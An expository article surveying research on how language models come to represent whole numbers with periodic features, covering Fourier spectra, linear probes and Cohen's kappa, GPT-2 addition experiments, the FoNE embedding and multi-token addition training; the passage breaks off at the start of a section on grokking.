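# How periodic number features emerge in language model pretraining and vary with model size

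## How periodic structure in number embeddings is measured

Language models trained on ordinary text represent whole numbers partly with repeating patterns. In the vectors a model stores for 0, 1, 2 and so on, some components rise and fall every two numbers, others every five or ten. Researchers have found the same periods in models of different sizes and designs, although nobody builds them in. They detect the patterns with a Fourier transform, which finds waves in a sequence, and with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a number's remainder after division by the period can be recovered from its vector. The two methods can give different results, and much of the research on where the patterns come from depends on the difference between them.

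### Tokens and number embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its index. The model uses the index to look up the token's embedding, a vector stored in a table with one row per token. All later layers build on this embedding. Where 47 is a single token, its row is the number embedding of 47. The index is arbitrary and does not indicate that 47 follows 46 or that it ends in the same digit as 57.

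Number embeddings start out random, so any order among them comes from training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of general text, and each batch of predictions leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, including the embeddings. Developers sometimes save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment, and researchers can use a series of them to follow the order as it forms.

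The tokenizer determines which numbers have their own row in the embedding matrix. Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes as a form of compression. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, so only frequent numbers get their own token. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a single token for every number from 0 to 520, but above that some numbers are split, and the splits are erratic. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) shows that 2249 becomes 2 and 249, 2250 becomes 22 and 50, and 2251 becomes 225 and 1. The same post reports that every year from 1930 to 2020 has a single token, presumably because dates are so common in text.

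Designers of later models split numbers into tokens by a fixed rule. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) reports that Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models have one token for each number from 0 to 999 and split longer numbers into three-digit chunks from the left, so 21645 becomes 216 and 45. Other models, such as Mistral 7B, give each digit its own token. These models have only ten number embeddings, so researchers studying how they represent 47 have to look at the hidden states, the vectors that the models' layers compute from the embeddings.

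### The first reports

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found outlying peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the 521 number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, and similar patterns in other pretrained models. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) showed that the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B contain a separate circular pattern for each decimal digit of a number. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the output of the first layer of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and modelled its numbers as a helix that combines a straight line for magnitude with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

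Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found an earlier sign of periodic structure in *Successor Heads*, a study of the parts of a model that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 12 into 13. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, they isolated ten features, one for each last digit, so that 2, 32 and 172 share a feature. They also trained a linear probe on numerals alone to recover the position modulo 10, and it gave the right answer for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as month names and number words. They did not use a Fourier transform, but a feature shared by all numbers with the same last digit repeats with period 10.

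Kantamneni and Tegmark consider these periods surprising at first but sensible on reflection, since the last digit of a decimal number repeats every ten steps and knowing whether a number is even is useful for many tasks. This makes the periods plausible, but it doesn't explain how a model that only predicts text arrives at them or what exactly it has learned.

### The Fourier transform along the number line

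Take one coordinate of the embedding and write down its value for 0, for 1, for 2, and so on up to N − 1. The result is a signal, in which the number plays the part that time plays in a sound recording. The discrete Fourier transform breaks the signal into waves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, whose notation is convenient here, write it for all coordinates at once:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

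Here e(n) is the embedding of n, and ν is a frequency in cycles per step, with values k/N for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1. As n increases, the factor exp(−2πiνn) moves around a circle, completing one turn every 1/ν numbers, which is the period. If a coordinate of the embedding rises and falls with the same period, the products in the sum line up and the total is large; otherwise they point in all directions and cancel.

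F(ν) still has one entry for each of the d coordinates of the embedding. The power at ν is the sum of their squared sizes:

‖F(ν)‖² = |F₁(ν)|² + |F₂(ν)|² + … + |F_d(ν)|²

This sum measures how strong a wave is across the whole embedding, but not which directions it appears in. Because embeddings consist of real numbers, the power at ν equals the power at 1 − ν, so plots usually stop at ν = 1/2. That frequency corresponds to period 2, the fastest oscillation possible in a sequence indexed by whole numbers.

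The choice of N matters because a wave produces a sharp peak only if a whole number of its cycles fits into the range. Llama 3's range meets this condition for periods 2, 5 and 10, since 1,000 is divisible by all three. GPT-2's unbroken run has 521 numbers, and 521 is prime, so Zhou and colleagues used waves with periods 520/k, which include exactly 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose a range of 360 numbers for GPT-J because 360 has many divisors.

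A Fourier spike is a peak at one period that stands out from the neighbouring frequencies. Fu and colleagues divide the spectrum by its median so that models with larger or smaller embeddings can be shown on the same plot, but they set no threshold for spikes and identify them by eye. Peaks have to be compared with their neighbours because embeddings also change gradually as numbers get larger, which adds power at low frequencies.

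One frequency is often too little. Suppose that some coordinate equals 1 for every number ending in 7 and 0 for all others. It repeats every ten numbers, yet it looks nothing like a smooth wave, and its transform spreads the power equally over the frequencies 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 9/10. These are the harmonics of period 10. To capture any pattern that repeats every T numbers, whatever its shape, Fu and colleagues add up the power at all the harmonics:

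Φ(T) = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T − 1)/T)‖²

| Remainder on division by | Frequencies that count towards Φ(T) | Periods of these waves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 5 and 2.5 |
| 10 | 1/10, 2/10, …, 9/10 | 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 |

As the table shows, the 2.5 in Zhou and colleagues' list is the second harmonic of period 5. All four of their peaks are harmonics of period 10, so all four could belong to patterns that depend only on the last digit. They do not report the remaining harmonic, 3.33, among the outliers for the embeddings, but it appears (as 3.3) in the layer outputs of a GPT-2-XL that they fine-tuned on multiplication.

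Harmonic power also has a geometric meaning. The residue of n mod T is the remainder when n is divided by T, so the residue of 47 mod 10 is 7. Residues sort the numbers into T classes, and each class has an average embedding. Fu and colleagues prove that, when T divides N, Φ(T)/N equals the mean squared distance of these class averages from the average of all the embeddings. Harmonic power is therefore zero when the class averages coincide and grows as they spread apart.

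### Linear probes and Cohen's kappa

The distance between class centres doesn't measure how widely each class scatters around its own centre. Both affect how well a classifier can separate the classes, so the direct test is to train one. A linear probe here is a logistic regression with T classes, one per residue. It uses a set of weights and an offset for each residue to compute a score from the embedding, then picks the residue with the highest score. This divides the embedding space into T convex regions with flat boundaries, where convex means that the line segment between any two points in a region stays inside it.

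The probe must be tested on numbers it was not trained on. The models that Fu and colleagues trained have 1,024-dimensional embeddings, and there are only 1,000 numbers to classify. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling, even a random one, so a perfect score on the training numbers would not be evidence of periodic structure. Fu and colleagues use ten-fold cross-validation. They fit the probe on nine tenths of the numbers, score it on the rest, repeat this for each of the ten parts, and average the results over three random seeds.

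Accuracy alone is awkward to compare across values of T, because guessing gets half of all parities right but only a tenth of all last digits. Cohen's kappa rescales it:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa (κ) rescales a probe's accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect classification is 1, or 100%. A probe that predicts the last digit with 55% accuracy has κ = (0.55 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.50, since chance is 10%. With the same accuracy at predicting whether a number is odd or even, where chance is 50%, it has κ = (0.55 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.10. A probe that does worse than chance has a negative kappa.

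Levy and Geva used a circular probe instead of a linear one. It maps a hidden state to a point in the plane and reads a digit from the point's angle. The target for a digit t in base b is the point (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)), so in base 10 the digit 9 sits next to 0. They fitted one probe per digit position on 1,800 numbers and tested on another 200. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of held-out numbers for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases the figure stayed below about 20%, with base 5 a partial exception. The agreement between the two models is informative because Llama 3 8B has a thousand number tokens and Mistral 7B has only ten, yet both encode decimal digits in their hidden states.

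### Ten points on a circle

A small invented case shows how spectrum and probe relate. Let the embedding of n have just two coordinates:

e(n) = (cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

All numbers with the same last digit share a point, and the ten points form a regular decagon with the digits in order around it. The only wave present has period 10. Over the numbers 0 to 999, its power is 500 at ν = 1/10 and 500 at the mirror frequency 9/10. So Φ(10) = 1,000, while Φ(2) and Φ(5) are zero.

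A linear probe classifies the last digit perfectly (κ = 1 for T = 10) because the ten digits lie at the corners of a decagon, and a straight line can separate each corner from the other nine.

If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, a linear probe cannot separate the even digits from the odd ones. The even digits form a pentagon, and the odd digits form another with the same centre, turned by 36 degrees. The probe would have to put the two sets in separate convex regions, but any convex region that holds all of either set also contains the centre, so the regions would overlap.

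The residue mod 5 cannot be separated either. Its classes are the pairs 0 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9, and the two numbers in each pair sit at opposite ends of a diameter. The five diameters cross at the centre, so the centre would have to belong to all five regions at once.

The fitted probe does no better than chance here, for a reason that holds generally. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, whose slope at zero weights depends only on how far each class average lies from the overall average. When all the averages coincide, the slope is zero, so zero weights are the best solution and the probe gives every class the same probability. Some linear probes can still beat chance when Φ(T) is zero, so the claim by Fu and colleagues that none can is, taken literally, slightly too strong. For example, a line that separates the digit 0 from the other nine, calling it even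 and the rest odd, is right for six digits out of ten. But training does not find that line, and it would be a poor way to tell odd from even.

With only the period-10 circle, a linear probe can read the last digit but not parity or the residue mod 5. Adding waves of periods 2 and 5 makes all three readable. A third coordinate that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones is a wave of period 2, and a flat boundary halfway between the two values separates even from odd numbers without error. Two more coordinates, cos(2πn/5) and sin(2πn/5), place the five residues mod 5 at the corners of a pentagon, where a probe can tell them apart. The original circle is then no longer needed even for the last digit, because parity and the residue mod 5 together determine it. Their ten combinations form the corners of a prism, and a flat boundary can separate each corner from the rest.

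In real measurements, a probe for the residue mod 5 can score below a probe for the last digit, even though the last digit determines that residue. In the main 300-million-parameter Transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on web text, κ was 96.1% for T = 2, 85.4% for T = 10 and 63.5% for T = 5. The last two values correspond to accuracies of about 87% for the last digit and 71% for the residue mod 5, so reducing the predicted last digit mod 5 would have beaten the direct probe by at least 16 points. The embedding contained the information, but in a form that five flat-sided regions could not fully use. The circle would have this effect, as would a milder version in which period-5 waves are present but weak relative to the scatter within each class. The scores alone cannot establish that the Transformer's embeddings are arranged this way.

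Kappa measures what a linear classifier can read from an embedding, which may be less than the embedding contains. The spectrum registers a wave whether or not any classifier can use it. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model's number embeddings have a spike at period T and whether a linear probe can recover the residue mod T, a property called residue separability here. Fu and colleagues call the emergence of spikes spectral convergence and the emergence of residue separability geometric convergence. A fitted probe cannot beat guessing without harmonic power, but they also prove that harmonic power of any size is compatible with a probe that barely beats guessing. Zhou and colleagues inspected spectra, while Gould and colleagues and Levy and Geva trained probes, so the early reports of "periodic" numbers do not all establish the same thing.

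## GPT-2 trained on addition with and without pretraining

The claim that periodic number features come from pretraining goes back to experiments by Zhou and colleagues. They trained one copy of GPT-2-XL on addition after pretraining it on general text, and trained another on the same problems from random weights. The pretrained copy has Fourier spikes in its number embeddings and adds almost perfectly. The other copy has no such spikes and makes about twenty times as many mistakes. They concluded that pretraining "is crucial for this mechanism", meaning a way of adding numbers that relies on periodic features.

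### The addition task

Each problem is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 260. No answer exceeds 520, so every operand and answer is a single GPT-2 token. Zhou and colleagues wrote each pair of numbers in only one of five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93" or "Calculate 15 + 93". They shuffled the problems and set aside 27,400 for training, 3,420 for validation and 3,420 for testing. The total is close to 34,191, the number of pairs when order doesn't matter, so 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 most likely count as one problem. If so, a network could not pass the test by recalling training examples with the operands swapped.

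The pretrained copy was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrow task, by going through the 27,400 training problems 50 times. The randomly initialised copy went through the same problems 500 times, with a starting learning rate ten times higher. On the test problems, the fine-tuned network reached 99.74% accuracy (about 9 wrong answers) and the network trained from scratch reached 94.44% (about 190).

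### How the fine-tuned network adds 15 and 93

GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, each with two modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector h, so that after layer ℓ

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

After the last layer, the model multiplies h by an output matrix with one row per token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the model assigns higher probability to tokens with higher logits.

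Since h is a sum, the same multiplication also works on an intermediate h or on the output of a single module. Multiplying an intermediate h gives the answer the network would produce if it stopped at that point. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer is rarely exactly right but often within 10 of the correct sum. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the network computes the sum in stages, since a network that had memorised the answers would retrieve each one in a single step.

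For the problem 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 raises the logits of numbers congruent to the answer, 108, mod 5 and mod 10. Many MLPs also raise the logits of a broad range of numbers around 108. Zhou and colleagues call the broad contributions "approximation" and the periodic ones "classification".

The logits for 0 to 520 form a sequence along the number line, so the Fourier transform applies to them as it does to the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues count a wave as high-frequency if its period is 10.4 or less, so that at least 50 cycles fit into 520 numbers. Averaged over all test problems and the last 15 layers, the high-frequency part of the logits has outliers near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, the same periods as in the embeddings. Unlike the attention outputs, the MLP outputs also contain strong low frequencies.

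A calculation shows why a network would need both. Take four waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, each with a height of 1 and a peak at 108. Their sum is 4 at 108 and at every other number that ends in 8, such as 98 and 118. The sum is −0.69 at 107 and 109, and it never exceeds 0.81 at whole numbers that end in a digit other than 8. These waves identify the last digit clearly, but they leave 52 candidates between 0 and 520.

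A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108, by contrast, separates numbers that are far apart but barely distinguishes neighbors. It falls from 1 at 108 to −1 at 368, but is still 0.9999 at 109. When all five waves are added, 108 has the highest total. The slow wave doesn't have to peak exactly at 108. If it peaks at 104, 108 is still closer to the peak than 98 or 118 and still has the highest total.

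The network's own logits for this problem behave similarly, and the five largest Fourier components are enough to give 108 the highest score. Zhou and colleagues also reran the network on the whole task with only one Fourier component left in the module outputs. With only the period-2 component, it got the parity of the sum right in 99.59% of cases. With only the period-520 component, it missed the exact sum about 96.5% of the time, and its answers formed a bell curve around the correct one.

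### Removing frequencies from the network

Zhou and colleagues filtered the module outputs to test whether the waves in the logits were a by-product that the network could do without. They replaced each output with the nearest vector whose number logits contain none of the unwanted frequencies. They did this in every layer, for the attention modules, the MLPs or both.

| Modules filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
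|---|---|---|
| None | 99.74% | 99.74% |
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Attention and MLP | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The network needs both high and low frequencies. Its accuracy drops to 27.08% when both the attention and MLP modules lose their high frequencies, and to 5.94% when both lose their low frequencies. The sizes of the errors fit the account of approximation and classification. When only the MLPs lose their low frequencies, every error is a multiple of 10, so the network still gets the last digit right but misjudges the size of the answer. Removing high frequencies from only the attention modules produces errors smaller than 6, which means the network still approximates the answer.

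Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate and attention modules mainly classify. The table supports this division only as a tendency. Removing high frequencies lowers accuracy by 21 points when done only in the attention modules, by less than 2 points when done only in the MLPs, and by 73 points when done in both, so each kind of module must be able to partly compensate for the other's loss. The filter removes all frequencies with periods of about 10 or less, not just those at the four peaks. It therefore shows that the network needs high frequencies, while the evidence that periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 contribute most comes from the spectra.

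Fine-tuning could have created this mechanism, so Zhou and colleagues also tested models that had no extra training on addition. They gave GPT-J and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, four solved examples in the prompt before a new problem. The logits of both models had outliers near the same four periods. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and Phi-2's in 73%.

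Zhou and colleagues could study only the answers of closed models. All wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM 2. They only hypothesize from this that these models also use Fourier features. The evidence is weak because any method that works out the last digit separately, including column addition as taught in school, would tend to produce such errors.

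### The network trained from scratch

In the GPT-2-XL trained only on addition, neither the number embeddings nor the logits have high-frequency outliers. No layer has a visible periodic pattern in its logits, and the MLP in layer 40 alone determines the answer. All of the network's wrong answers on the test set are within 2 of the correct sum, and many are off by one.

Zhou and colleagues infer that this network approximates the sum without computing any residues. The errors fit that reading, because a network that reliably computed the last digit would not be off by one. But a spectrum without outliers can still contain high frequencies, so it doesn't establish their further claim that models trained from scratch use only low-frequency features. Suppose the logit of 108 were 1 and all the others 0. This is the most precise answer possible, but its power is almost the same at every frequency,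 so no peak would stand out. A network that learned to pick out single numbers in some way unrelated to periods would also have a spectrum without spikes.

The accuracy of the network trained from scratch supports the same conclusion. It gives the exact sum in 94.44% of cases, whereas the fine-tuned network does so in 27.08% with its high frequencies removed. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the fine-tuned network had no chance to adapt to the filter. Still, the network trained from scratch separates neighbouring sums most of the time, which a few low-frequency waves would do poorly. How it does this remains open, because Zhou and colleagues report filtering results only for the fine-tuned network.

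### Transplanting the embeddings

Fine-tuning starts with pretrained weights in every layer, so comparing the two large networks cannot show which of those weights matter. To narrow this down, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, on the same problems. Starting from random weights, it reached a test accuracy of 53.95% after 700 passes through the training set. They then repeated the training with token embeddings from the pretrained GPT-2-small, which they froze so that training could not change them. All the other weights were random as before. This network learned much faster and reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

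| Network | Weights at the start | Passes through the data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | All pretrained | 50 | 99.74% |
| GPT-2-XL | All random | 500 | 94.44% |
| GPT-2-small | All random | 700 | 53.95% |
| GPT-2-small | Pretrained embeddings (frozen), the rest random | 700 | 100% |

The two small networks have the same architecture and train on the same problems for the same number of passes. The only difference is that the second uses pretrained embeddings. The first network failed on almost half of the test problems, while the second made no mistakes. The attention modules and MLPs can evidently learn to add from addition problems alone if they receive the numbers in a suitable form.

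It is harder to tell whether the periodic part of the embeddings made the difference, because pretrained embeddings also vary with the size of a number. When Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-2's number embeddings into ten clusters, the groups reflected both magnitude and whether a number was a multiple of 10. The transplant copies all of this structure together. A sharper test would transplant only the waves of periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, or everything except them, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report results for a network with frozen random embeddings, which would show whether freezing alone has an effect.

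They report that Fourier features appear in the logits of most layers of the transplanted network, and they see this as a sign that it has learned to use them. Some of that pattern would appear anyway. GPT-2 uses the same table to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, so the frozen embeddings also serve as the output matrix. A number's logit is the product of a module's output and that number's row in the table. If the rows contain strong waves of period 10, the logits will tend to contain them too, whatever the module has computed. The same caution applies to the logit spectra of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. The filtering results are better evidence of use because they measure the effect on the answers.

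### Number embeddings built by hand

If periodic features help a network to add, it should be possible to write them directly into the embeddings and skip pretraining. Zhou, Fu and colleagues tried this with the Fourier Number Embedding in *FoNE* (2025), later presented at ICLR 2026. All four researchers behind the GPT-2 experiments were on the team, along with one new member, so this is not an independent check.

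FoNE treats a number of any length as one token and places it on one circle per digit. Each circle has a cosine and a sine coordinate, like the ten-point circle described earlier, and the periods are powers of ten. A whole number of up to three digits has circles of periods 10, 100 and 1,000, for six coordinates in total. Digits after the decimal point add circles of periods 1, 0.1 and so on. The remaining coordinates are zero, and the model adds this vector to the ordinary embedding of a token that stands for any number.

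On these circles, addition becomes rotation. At period 10, the number 15 lies half a turn from the starting point and 93 lies three tenths of a turn from it. Together they make eight tenths of a turn, which is the position of 8, the last digit of 108. At period 100 the turns are 15 and 93 hundredths, which add up to one full turn and 8 hundredths, so the last two digits are 08. A network can compute the coordinates of the new point with the standard formulas:

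cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Each circle gives the sum modulo its own period without information from the others. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) also says that FoNE makes addition a simple local operation, but judges the method unsuitable overall against a wider list of requirements for number embeddings.

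FoNE also changes how a model outputs numbers. Each digit of the answer has its own two coordinates in the last hidden state. The model compares each pair of coordinates with ten points on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the best match. This lets it output the whole number in one step.

To test FoNE, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of Llama-3.2-1B, in several sizes, from random weights. One task was to add six-digit numbers with three digits after the decimal point. With FoNE, a network of 37.55 million parameters reached 99% accuracy after training on 6,400 examples. Networks that split numbers into single digits, or into the chunks of the Llama tokenizer, needed 409,600 examples, 64 times as many. With 51,200 examples, the FoNE network made no mistakes. Even with only 3,200, it did better than a pretrained Llama-3.2-1B they had fine-tuned on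 the task. In the conference version, they report the same advantage over the fine-tuned Llama for subtraction and multiplication, and 100% accuracy on more than 100,000 test examples across the three operations.

These results make it more plausible that periodic embeddings helped the transplanted GPT-2-small, because FoNE encodes numbers entirely as waves. But the FoNE network also received each number whole and had a separate output for every digit, while the competing networks had to assemble each number from several tokens and write the answer in pieces. These differences may explain some of the 64-fold reduction. The fine-tuned Llama was at the same disadvantage, since its pretrained embeddings represent only chunks of a number rather than the whole number.

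FoNE's circles also have periods 10, 100 and 1,000, and none has period 2 or 5. The experiment therefore supports periodic number codes in general, but not the particular periods found in pretrained models. Because people chose the code, the experiment is not evidence about how a model that only reads text would learn one.

### Testing the inference from GPT-2

There is good evidence that pretraining on text can produce the spikes. Zhou and colleagues found them in GPT-2-XL before any fine-tuning, so training on addition problems did not create them. They also found the spikes in Phi-2 and in RoBERTa, an older model that learns by filling in missing words. The GPT-2 experiments leave uncertain which aspect of pretraining is responsible and whether a network could acquire the features without pretraining.

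The two copies of GPT-2-XL differ in several ways, any of which could explain why only one has periodic embeddings. The pretrained copy was first trained on a large and varied body of general text, in which numbers appear as dates, prices, page numbers and much else, while the other was trained only on the same 27,400 addition problems, repeated 500 times. The pretrained copy also began addition training with useful weights in all 48 layers, rather than random ones. The transplant separates the effect of the embeddings from that of the other pretrained weights. It shows what the embeddings contribute to learning addition, but not whether they became periodic because of the content of the pretraining text or its amount.

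A failure to find periodic features after one kind of addition training is also limited evidence that pretraining is necessary. Every number in these problems is a single token, and numbers above 260 occur only as answers, so the network trained from scratch had less to learn from for half of the embeddings in the spectrum. Zhou and colleagues used one optimizer, AdamW, and report a single accuracy for the large network, with no spread across random seeds. They name the small range of numbers as the main limitation of their work. Accuracy without pretraining ranged from 53.95% for the small network to 94.44% for the large one, which suggests that the details of the set-up matter. Fu and colleagues later obtained periodic embeddings from addition problems alone when the numbers spanned several tokens, so pretraining is not necessary in general.

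Fu and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote the GPT-2 paper, cite that paper as an example of inferring modular structure from Fourier spikes, and they call the inference unreliable. Their criticism applies to the embedding spectra but has less force against the filtering results, because removing the fast waves did ruin the answers. The lack of visible peaks in the network trained from scratch likewise doesn't prove that its embeddings contain no information about residues, and Zhou and colleagues didn't train a probe to check.

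Zhou and colleagues did not test the effect of scale in the GPT-2 experiments. They used finished models and never varied the amount of pretraining text. A model pretrained on a hundredth of the text might have had the same spikes, if they depend on how people use numbers in writing. To find out, researchers would have to change only the amount of text while keeping the network and the kind of text fixed, or follow a single model through its checkpoints to see when the features appear.

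## When training on addition alone does produce periodic features

A Transformer trained only on addition, without any text, can learn periodic number embeddings if the numbers span several tokens. Fu and colleagues trained networks from random weights on two kinds of addition problems. With operands of up to nine digits, the number embeddings developed Fourier spikes, and linear probes recovered the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When each operand and answer fit into one token, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the spectra differed from run to run and the probes stayed near chance. The likely reason is that carrying in long sums makes a token wrap around from 999 to 0, which never happens when the whole sum fits into one token.

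### Long and short sums

The networks have about 320 million parameters, 131 million of them in the embedding table. Each number from 0 to 999 is a single token, and each problem has the form a + b = c. Fu and colleagues trained the networks only on errors in predicting the answer, c. Each run lasted 3 billion tokens.

The long sums used operands of one to nine digits, with the lengths balanced. Uniform sampling below a billion would have made 90% of the operands nine digits long. The short sums included every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 whose sum is at most 999. There are 500,500 such pairs, counting 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 separately, and training on 3 billion tokens repeated each pair about 1,000 times.

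They ran each task with two optimizers, using two random seeds for each. An optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes. AdamW is a standard choice, and Muon is a newer method for the weight matrices of the hidden layers. In their listed Muon settings, AdamW still updates the embeddings, so Muon influences them only through the rest of the network.

| | Operands of up to nine digits | Operands and sums of up to three digits |
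|---|---|---|
| Tokens per operand | One to three | One |
| Fourier spectrum | Same sharp peaks under both optimizers | Varies with optimizer and seed |
| Linear probes for mod 2, 5 and 10 | Near-perfect | Near chance |
| Circular probe for the last digit | 84% correct | 11% correct |
| Accuracy during training | Rises smoothly to near 100% | Depends on optimizer and seed |

Like the probe that Levy and Geva used on pretrained models, the circular probe maps each number to a point in the plane and reads the last digit from the point's angle. Its 11% accuracy on short sums is close to chance, so that network has no usable circular representation of last digits.

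The probe's 84% accuracy also suggests that the other network's embeddings contain more than parity and the residue mod 5. If they had only waves of periods 2, 2.5 and 5, the probe would place every odd digit in the plane at the same offset from the even digit that shares its residue mod 5. But on a circle of ten digits, the offsets from 0 to 5, 2 to 7, 4 to 9, 6 to 1 and 8 to 3 point in five different directions, so at most one of these pairs could have both digits in the right place. The probe could then get at most six of the ten digits right, or 60%. So a wave of period 10, or its third harmonic, is very probably present too.

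### Carrying from one token to the next

Take the sum 418,765 + 253,592 = 672,357. The tokenizer turns the operands into 418 and 765, and 253 and 592, and the answer into 672 and 357. The right-hand tokens add up to more than a token can hold:

765 + 592 = 1,357 = 1,000 + 357

The answer's last token is 357, and a carry of 1 goes to the left:

418 + 253 + 1 = 672

Fu and colleagues write this rule for every position i, counted from the right, as

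c(i) = (a(i) + b(i) + γ(i)) mod 1000

where the carry γ(i) is 0 or 1, and γ(0) = 0. Each output token is therefore a sum mod 1000. The network produces 672 before 357, so it needs the carry early, and for that it must detect that 765 and 592 together exceed 999. That depends on magnitude. The last token depends only on the remainder. It is 357 for 765 + 592 and also for 300 + 57, although the first sum is larger by 1,000.

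Training shapes the embeddings through both the input and the output, because the networks have tied embeddings. The logit of a number c is h · e(c), where h is the last layer's output and e(c) is the vector that also represents c as an input. The sums 357 and 1,357 must both lead to an h that has a larger product with e(357) than with any other embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings to make this possible, and the same vectors then represent the operands in the next problem.

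Fu and colleagues point out that the short sums never wrap, so the examples would look the same in arithmetic mod 1000 or mod 1111. Of the million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, the short task keeps the 500,500 whose sums stay below 1000. It leaves out the 499,500 that, under mod 1000, would have forced the network to treat a sum like 1,357 as 357.

### Networks trained on modular addition

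Researchers had already found periodic embeddings in small networks trained only on arithmetic, but those tasks used modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 mod 113, with each number as a single token. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

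The finished network adds by rotation. Its embedding of a number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The attention layer and the MLP combine the waves of both operands into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The output weights then give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct answer. A single wave separates neighbouring answers poorly, so the network adds up the scores for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Only the right answer is at the peak of all five waves. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies made it slightly better.

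This scoring rule shows why wrap-around restricts the periods. If a + b exceeds 112, the correct c is smaller than a + b by 113. For the score to still peak, the wave must complete a whole number of cycles in 113 steps. For the last token of a long sum in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, a + b − c is either 0 or 1,000, so the wave must complete a whole number of cycles in 1,000 steps. For a short sum, a + b − c is always 0, so the cosine is 1 for every w, and a wave of period 7.3 works as well as one of period 10. A network that adds short sums with waves can therefore use almost any frequencies. This fits the Muon runs on short sums, whose spectra have peaks that do not match any of the periods expected from decimal arithmetic.

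The account is less complete for the long sums. Wrapping at 1,000 permits 500 frequencies, from 1/1000 to 500/1000, and only five of them are harmonics of period 10, so something else must favour those five. Fu and colleagues argue that the task pushes the embeddings towards high harmonic power at period 1,000, Φ(1000), and hence towards non-trivial Φ(T) for every T that divides 1,000. The second step does not follow. Among the numbers 0 to 999, each residue class mod 1000 has just one member, so Φ(1000) is the power at all frequencies except zero. Any table of differing vectors, even a random one, therefore has high Φ(1000). For example, a table whose only wave completes three cycles in 1,000 numbers has high Φ(1000) but no power at the harmonics of period 10.

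The tokenizer may supply the missing pressure. Llama 3 cuts long numbers into chunks from the left, so it would write the answer to 765 + 592 as 135 and 7, where the last token is the sum mod 10. A five-digit answer ends in a two-digit token, which is the sum mod 100. If the addition runs used this rule, networks often had to compute the last digit of a sum directly from three-digit tokens. By the argument above, a wave that supports this must complete a whole number of cycles in ten steps, so the waves that work are exactly the harmonics of period 10. The formula for c(i) assumes chunks that line up from the right, so it does not cover these cases. This explanation is a conjecture that a run with chunks cut from the right could test.

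Tied embeddings also matter less than the derivation suggests. Tying gives the output task a direct route to the embeddings, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for periodic features. Nanda and colleagues did not tie the input and output embeddings, and their input embeddings still became periodic because rotation requires the operands to be on circles. GPT-2 does tie them, but the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained only on addition had no spikes.

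### Grokking and smooth learning

The modular-addition network first memorised its training pairs, quickly reaching 100% accuracy on them while still failing on other pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking.

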